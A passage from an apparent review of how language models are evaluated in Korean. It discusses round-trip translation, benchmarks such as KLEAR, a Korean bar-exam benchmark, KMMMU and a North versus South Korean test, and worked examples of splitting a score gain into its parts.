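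Skorobogat and colleagues tested some of these worries with 60 more passages containing idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone. The models ranked almost the same as before (a correlation of 0.95), and the stronger ones often kept an awkward phrase through the chain instead of repairing it. These results are some reassurance that round trips rank models sensibly, but less so about errors that English can't express.

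The method does not cover local knowledge. KMMLU includes a question about the distance between an apartment building and a road, and a model could translate it perfectly in both directions without knowing the answer.

### Translation quality across languages

Issaka and colleagues and Skorobogat and colleagues reported results that look opposite, but they compared different things. Issaka and colleagues compared each model's scores in different languages and found a link between translation quality and other multilingual scores. For Phi-4, for instance, translation quality and reading comprehension correlated at 0.94 across 115 languages. Three months later, Skorobogat and colleagues compared different models and found that translation and the usual benchmarks diverged.

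A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Model A solves 90% of a set of problems in English and model B solves 60%. Both score nine-tenths as high in Korean as in English, and half as high in Swahili.

| | English | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 | 45 |
| Model B | 60 | 54 | 30 |

Each model's scores differ across languages only because it handles some languages better than others. The gap between the two models in every column comes entirely from how well they do mathematics. If a developer replaced B with A, the Korean score would rise by 27 points, even though A handles Korean no better than B.

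The earlier study's design makes this pattern more likely. It used models from 1 to 72 billion parameters with thinking modes off, and its languages ranged from French to some with very little text, so proficiency varied enormously. In Skorobogat and colleagues' comparison with user ratings, all the languages had plenty of text, and the two models in each pair differed most in reasoning.

Across languages, translation quality predicts scores better on some tests than on others. On Global-MMLU, the two best measures of translation quality had correlations above 0.92 with Phi-4's scores. The correlation was weakest on INCLUDE, where local knowledge matters most. On the arithmetic problems of MGSM, the typical correlation was 0.72, but that figure is hard to interpret because the models had to answer without showing their working. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation only as a quick first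 check, to be followed by specific tests.

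## Tests that hold knowledge, reasoning or language fixed

A model may get a Korean exam question wrong because it lacks the relevant fact, applies the fact incorrectly, or misinterprets the question. Several recent benchmarks vary the knowledge, reasoning or language a question requires and keep the other two as constant as possible.

### The same facts in a harder question

*KLEAR* first used GPT-5.4 to check what existing Korean exams demand, labelling 7,340 questions from CLIcK, KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro by how much work remains once a model has recalled the relevant fact.

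| What the question demands | Example from CLIcK | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court? | 61.1% |
| Using a rule whose condition the question states | Who decides custody when divorcing parents can't agree? | 10.4% |
| Judging whether a case meets a rule's condition | How can someone with large savings keep all of them insured? | 12.0% |
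| Choosing between competing rules | Which policy fits the view that a chancellor should lead all officials? | 16.4% |

The shares are approximate because two people who labelled 60 of the questions agreed on the level only 57% of the time. "Recall" here covers any fact, from Korean law to the properties of a metal, so 61.1% is not the share of questions that need local knowledge.

Three Korean models (LG's K-EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and Upstage's Solar Open) averaged 88.5% on questions that stated the condition and 60.0% on questions where rules competed. But the questions with competing rules also needed specialised knowledge far more often, so missing facts could explain the drop. To separate knowledge from the skill of applying it, the team wrote new questions that need the same facts as an existing question but more of that skill.

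They started from 243 exam questions, nearly all of them missed by at least two of the three Korean models. For each question, GPT-5.5 listed the rules and facts behind it, how they relate, and what the list leaves out. It then wrote harder questions that a reader could answer from the list alone.

One original question describes investigators who hang charcoal above fire debris in a closed container to collect traces of fuel, and asks the model to name the method. The answer is adsorption. An intermediate version mentions only small black grains of carbon, so the model must recognise what they do. The hardest version adds a hot water bath and a vial of solvent, which suggest steam distillation and solvent extraction. The answer is still adsorption, and the facts needed are the same.

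GPT-5.5 also checked each new question against eleven criteria, such as having exactly one right answer. The team then kept only questions that GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, got wrong. Questions that failed either check got one revision. Of 1,964 candidates, 623 passed. Human annotators reviewed 301 of these and approved 287. Of those, 78 have one rule to apply and 209 have competing rules.

The list of facts made a clear difference. Without it, 20.4% of the new questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% with it.

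The table shows the scores, including two further conditions for the questions with competing rules. In one, the model also received three relevant facts. In the other, it received those facts and statements about how they apply.

| Model | One rule | Competing rules | Competing rules, with facts | Competing rules, with facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
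| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 45.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 79.9 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 28.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 50.7 |

At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.3% and K-EXAONE 45.5%. Part of that gap comes from how the team built the test. They chose the original questions because the three Korean models had failed them. They also used OpenAI models to write and check the questions, which may favour GPT-6.1 Sol. The Korean models would probably still trail on a neutral set, but by less.

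### Missing facts or misapplied facts

Thirty of the original questions have new versions at both levels, with one rule and with competing rules. GPT-5.4 read the Korean models' reasoning on all three sets and classified each error. Application failures, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but misuses it, made up 37.3% of errors on the original questions, 60.0% on the versions with one rule and 76.9% on those with competing rules.

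The direction of the rise is believable, but its size is doubtful. The percentages are consistent with 28 knowledge failures in 90 answers to the original questions and 13 in 129 answers to the hardest versions. If both versions need the same facts, a model that lacked a fact on the original should usually lack it on the hardest version too, so the rate should not fall by two-thirds. Choosing questions that the models had failed probably inflated the rate on the original questions. The classifier may also count a missing fact as a misapplied one when the model reasons at length around it.

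The effect of supplying facts supports the same conclusion. On questions with competing rules, giving the Korean models three facts raised their average from 37.0% to 67.6%, eliminating almost half of their errors. Yet GPT-5.4 had attributed only about a fifth of their errors at that level to missing knowledge. Either the models lacked more facts than their reasoning suggested, or the three facts also showed them which rules to consider.

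Statements about how the facts apply raised the average further, to 81.3%. Some of these statements come close to giving the answer. In the fire example, A.X K1 recalled all the methods but chose a wrong one, then a different wrong one when given their definitions. It answered correctly only after reading that capturing vapour on a material before moving it to a solvent counts as adsorption.

When a question required applying only one rule, supplying the facts alone raised the Korean models' score from 49.1% to 86.8%. A developer could supply such facts through search, without training on more Korean text. When rules compete, the models' reasoning would also have to improve.

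There are too few matched sets to measure how much harder the top level is. Seven of the eight models scored lower on the versions with competing rules than on those with one rule, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. Only A.X K1's drop, from 51.7% to 21.7%, was statistically significant, and the team did not correct for testing eight models.

Screening with GPT-5-nano probably hides part of the difference. Before the final selection, the model got 26% of the one-rule questions and 36% of the competing-rule questions wrong among those based on the simplest type of original. Removing every question it could answer left unusually hard questions at both levels. The screening also means that the test partly reflects the weaknesses of one small model.

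*KLEAR* holds facts fixed but not language. Every question is in Korean, and those with competing rules average 349 characters, compared with 198 for the others. A model that misreads a long question may appear to have misapplied a rule. When given the facts and their application, the Korean models did worst on questions derived from CLIcK, most of which concern the Korean language.

### Supplying the case law

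Court decisions are a clearer case of local knowledge, since Korean courts publish them in Korean and few other sources cover them. For *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark*, Oh, Hwang and On (2025) collected 283 five-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 Korean bar exams. They also retrieved the full court decisions cited in expert solutions, about four per question. Each model answered the questions once without these decisions and once with them provided. The benchmark also has 169 essay questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against detailed checklists.

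| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with precedents | Essays, from memory | Essays, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| A.X 4.0 (South Korea) | 49.1 | 71.3 | 34.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9 | 72.0 | 42.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, non-thinking | 40.9 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (South Korea) | 36.4 | 72.3 | 32.6 | 47.5 |
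| Qwen3 32B | 35.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 | 55.4 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 14B (South Korea) | 31.3 | 57.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.2 | 64.1 | 31.6 | 56.0 |

No model reached the 68.7% pass mark on the multiple-choice part from memory, but many did when given the precedents. The large reasoning models' average rose from 51.2% to 81.7%, so missing case law, which a model could not work out by thinking longer, explains roughly 30 of the 49 points they had lost.

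Oh and colleagues conclude that Korean models have more knowledge of Korean law than comparable models but are worse at reasoning with it. The essay scores fit this conclusion, since EXAONE started slightly ahead of Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B and ended 8 points behind both. The multiple-choice results fit less well, because EXAONE gained 36 points and Qwen3 32B gained 30. HyperCLOVA X gained less than most, but the researchers had to shorten the longest precedents because it could not process them whole.

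Korean training also did not produce the best knowledge of Korean law. Answering from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17 points higher than A.X 4.0, the best Korean model. Gemini is probably much larger, which may explain the difference.

Providing precedents may make the multiple-choice questions too easy. Many answer options restate what a court decided, so a model can sometimes compare an option with the matching passage, which tests careful reading more than legal reasoning. This is harder to do on the essays, where the best score was 74.9% even with precedents. The essay grades are less certain, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades agreed well with those of Korean lawyers on short questions (a correlation of about 0.9) but less well on the most heavily weighted ones (about 0.7).

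The wording of legal texts seems to matter much less than having them. *Korean Legal Texts Are Not Legally Korean* trained a model to rewrite articles of the Civil Code in plain modern Korean without changing their meaning, then tested six models on legal reasoning before and after the rewriting. Models with good Korean and legal knowledge gained at most 2.03 points, and weaker models did slightly worse.

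### Korean questions put into English

If a model knows the facts about Korea but reads Korean badly, it should do better when the same question is in English. *KMMMU*, the exam benchmark with images, tested this on 200 of its Korea-specific questions by translating the question and answer options and leaving the image unchanged.

| Model | Korean wording | English wording | Right only in Korean | Right only in English |
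|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 29.0% | 33 questions | 6 questions |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 40.0% | 38 questions | 2 questions |

Both models did much worse in English. The team concludes that the models lack local knowledge, not the ability to process Korean. The result is strong evidence against weak Korean as the main cause, since a model held back by its Korean would have done better with the English wording. It doesn't show what caused the remaining errors in Korean, some of which may come from misreading the image.

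The drop has several possible causes. Translation can erase a legal distinction. Korean regulations, for example, distinguish a "small vehicle", defined by engine size, from a "passenger vehicle", which can have up to 15 seats. On one question, a large Qwen model appears to have merged the two terms into one English expression while reasoning, and then applied the wrong standard. The models may also have memorized answers to some of these public exam questions from Korean training data, which would help only with the Korean wording.

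The team kept only questions that four earlier models, two of them from Google, had got wrong in Korean. This should have lowered Gemini 3 Flash's Korean score more than its English one, so the result is more convincing because the Korean score was still far higher.

The gap between Korea-specific questions and other questions varied by subject. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 23% on Korea-specific questions about business and public administration, compared with 70% on the other questions in that field. In law and ethics the scores were 28% and 65%. In engineering both were 31%. Administrative rules depend on a country's institutions much more than engineering principles do, so this is roughly the pattern that missing local knowledge would produce.

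### One language in two countries

North and South Koreans speak closely related varieties of one language but have developed different institutions and terms over nearly eight decades of division. *North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test dialect, social perspective and knowledge separately in 14 models.

A test of dialect used 708 mathematics and science questions in English, South Korean and North Korean versions. Former teachers from North Korea checked the North Korean versions. The models averaged 42% in English, 40% in South Korean and 38% in North Korean. Scores were low partly because the models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off where possible, but this restriction applied to all three versions. The unfamiliar variety of Korean therefore lowered the average score by about two points.

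To test perspective-taking, the researchers wrote 675 questions about matters such as health care and legal procedure. Each question has four options, including one that fits life in South Korea and one that fits life in North Korea, and the prompt specifies whose perspective to take. The models chose correctly 75% of the time for the South and 70% for the North. When the prompt told them to answer as a citizen born and raised in the North, their accuracy for the North fell to 63%, and in most of the new errors they chose the South Korean or outside view.

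The knowledge part has 382 questions from North Korean textbooks, laws and dictionaries, with no answer options. The average score was 21%. Some answers had the right idea in the wrong form, such as the South Korean spelling of 병진로선, the North's policy of "parallel development". Accepting these raised the average to 32%. For 141 of the questions, none of the 14 models gave the exact answer.

The 38% in science and 21% in knowledge aren't comparable, because the questions differ in format and difficulty. Park and colleagues also have no equally obscure questions about South Korea for comparison. The dialect result is the best controlled, and it suggests that a model trained on South Korean text can read North Korean text fairly well. The low knowledge scores are unsurprising for material that is hard to find online, but they show that a shared language doesn't give a model facts about North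 Korea.

### Changing only the language of a passage

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, removed the need for local knowledge by giving the model everything it had to know. Five models read an article and answered questions about it. The article was in one of 18 languages, while the questions and answers were always in English, so only reading could suffer. The articles come from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators produce versions in languages that few other sources cover. Korean is not among the 18.

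The study scores open answers by Token-F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The average score was 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 (about 17%) lower with articles in the other languages. It fell by 0.061 even for Portuguese, which has plenty of text, and by only 0.016 more on average for the other 16 languages.

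Part of this gap may come from differences in wording rather than failures to understand. With an English article, a model can copy phrases that probably also appear in the English reference answer. With a Portuguese article, it has to translate and may choose other words. Suppose the reference is "he gave up his farm" and the model writes "he sold his land". The answers share two words, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.44, though the meaning is close. Copying the phrase would have given an F1 of 1. This would explain why scores fell so much even for Portuguese, and why the gap was largest on questions about literal details.

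Some evidence suggests that models also read less well in less-resourced languages. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing the language of the article, they preferred answers based on articles in better-resourced languages in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended, so memorised English articles probably don't explain it. If Korean behaves like Portuguese, a large model loses little by reading in Korean, but Korean's script and grammar are much further from English than Portuguese's are.

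### Splitting a gain into parts

Matched questions and labels for local content let researchers split a rise in a Korean score into parts. In an invented example, 80% of a benchmark's questions are general and also exist in English, and the other 20% are local. A developer replaces an old model with a new one.

| Questions | Language | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (80%) | English | 60 | 80 |
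| General (80%) | Korean | 50 | 74 |
| Local (20%) | Korean | 40 | 46 |

The old model's overall Korean score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, and the new model's is 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 46 = 68.4. The gain of 20.4 points has three parts:

- Shared with English: 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 16 points
- Narrower language gap on general questions, from 10 points to 6: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points
- Local questions: 0.2 × (46 − 40) = 1.2 points

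By this count, nearly four-fifths of the gain comes from general capability. English text may not have produced that share, since training on a Korean algebra textbook could also raise both scores.

The split also depends on the scale. Measured in log-odds, the language gap hardly narrows, from 0.41 for the old model to 0.34 for the new one. Had it stayed at 0.41, the new model would have scored 72.7% on the general questions in Korean, not 74%. Only 1.3 points of the Korean gain would then come from a narrower gap, and the three parts would be 18.2, 1.0 and 1.2. Percentage points are useful for measuring how many more questions the model answers correctly in Korean, while log-odds are better for judging whether its handicap in Korean has changed.

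The mix of questions matters at least as much. With 20% general and 80% local questions, the same two models would show a gain of 9.6 points, half of it local. The shares would also depend on the rules for deciding which questions are local, as with the labels that Singh and colleagues' reviewers gave to Global-MMLU.

Several faults can distort such a breakdown even when the arithmetic is right. One is that the gap becomes too small to measure near the top of the scale. If a later model scored 97% in English and the log-odds gap stayed at 0.41, it would score 95.6% in Korean. On 250 questions, that is a difference of three or four answers, which a few errors in the answer key could hide.

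If translation faults made 5% of the Korean questions so unclear that models could only guess among four options, the new model would lose about 2.8 points in Korean, nearly half of its apparent six-point gap. The old model would lose about 1.8 points of its ten-point gap. The faulty questions would lower the new model's score more, hiding some of its progress in Korean.

Leaked questions can raise any of the three parts, depending on which questions leaked. If the new model had seen one in ten local questions during training and memorized the answers, it would gain 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6 points on the local questions. That would account for the whole improvement in the table, even if the model had learned nothing else about Korea.

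Better guessing could produce the same six points. The old model's 40% fits knowing 20% of the answers and guessing the rest. If the new model knew no more but could rule out one of the four options each time, its expected score would be

20 + 80/3 = 46.7%.

General capability would then also explain the gain on local questions. Asking those questions without answer options, as Ko and colleagues did in KoSimpleQA, would remove most of this effect.
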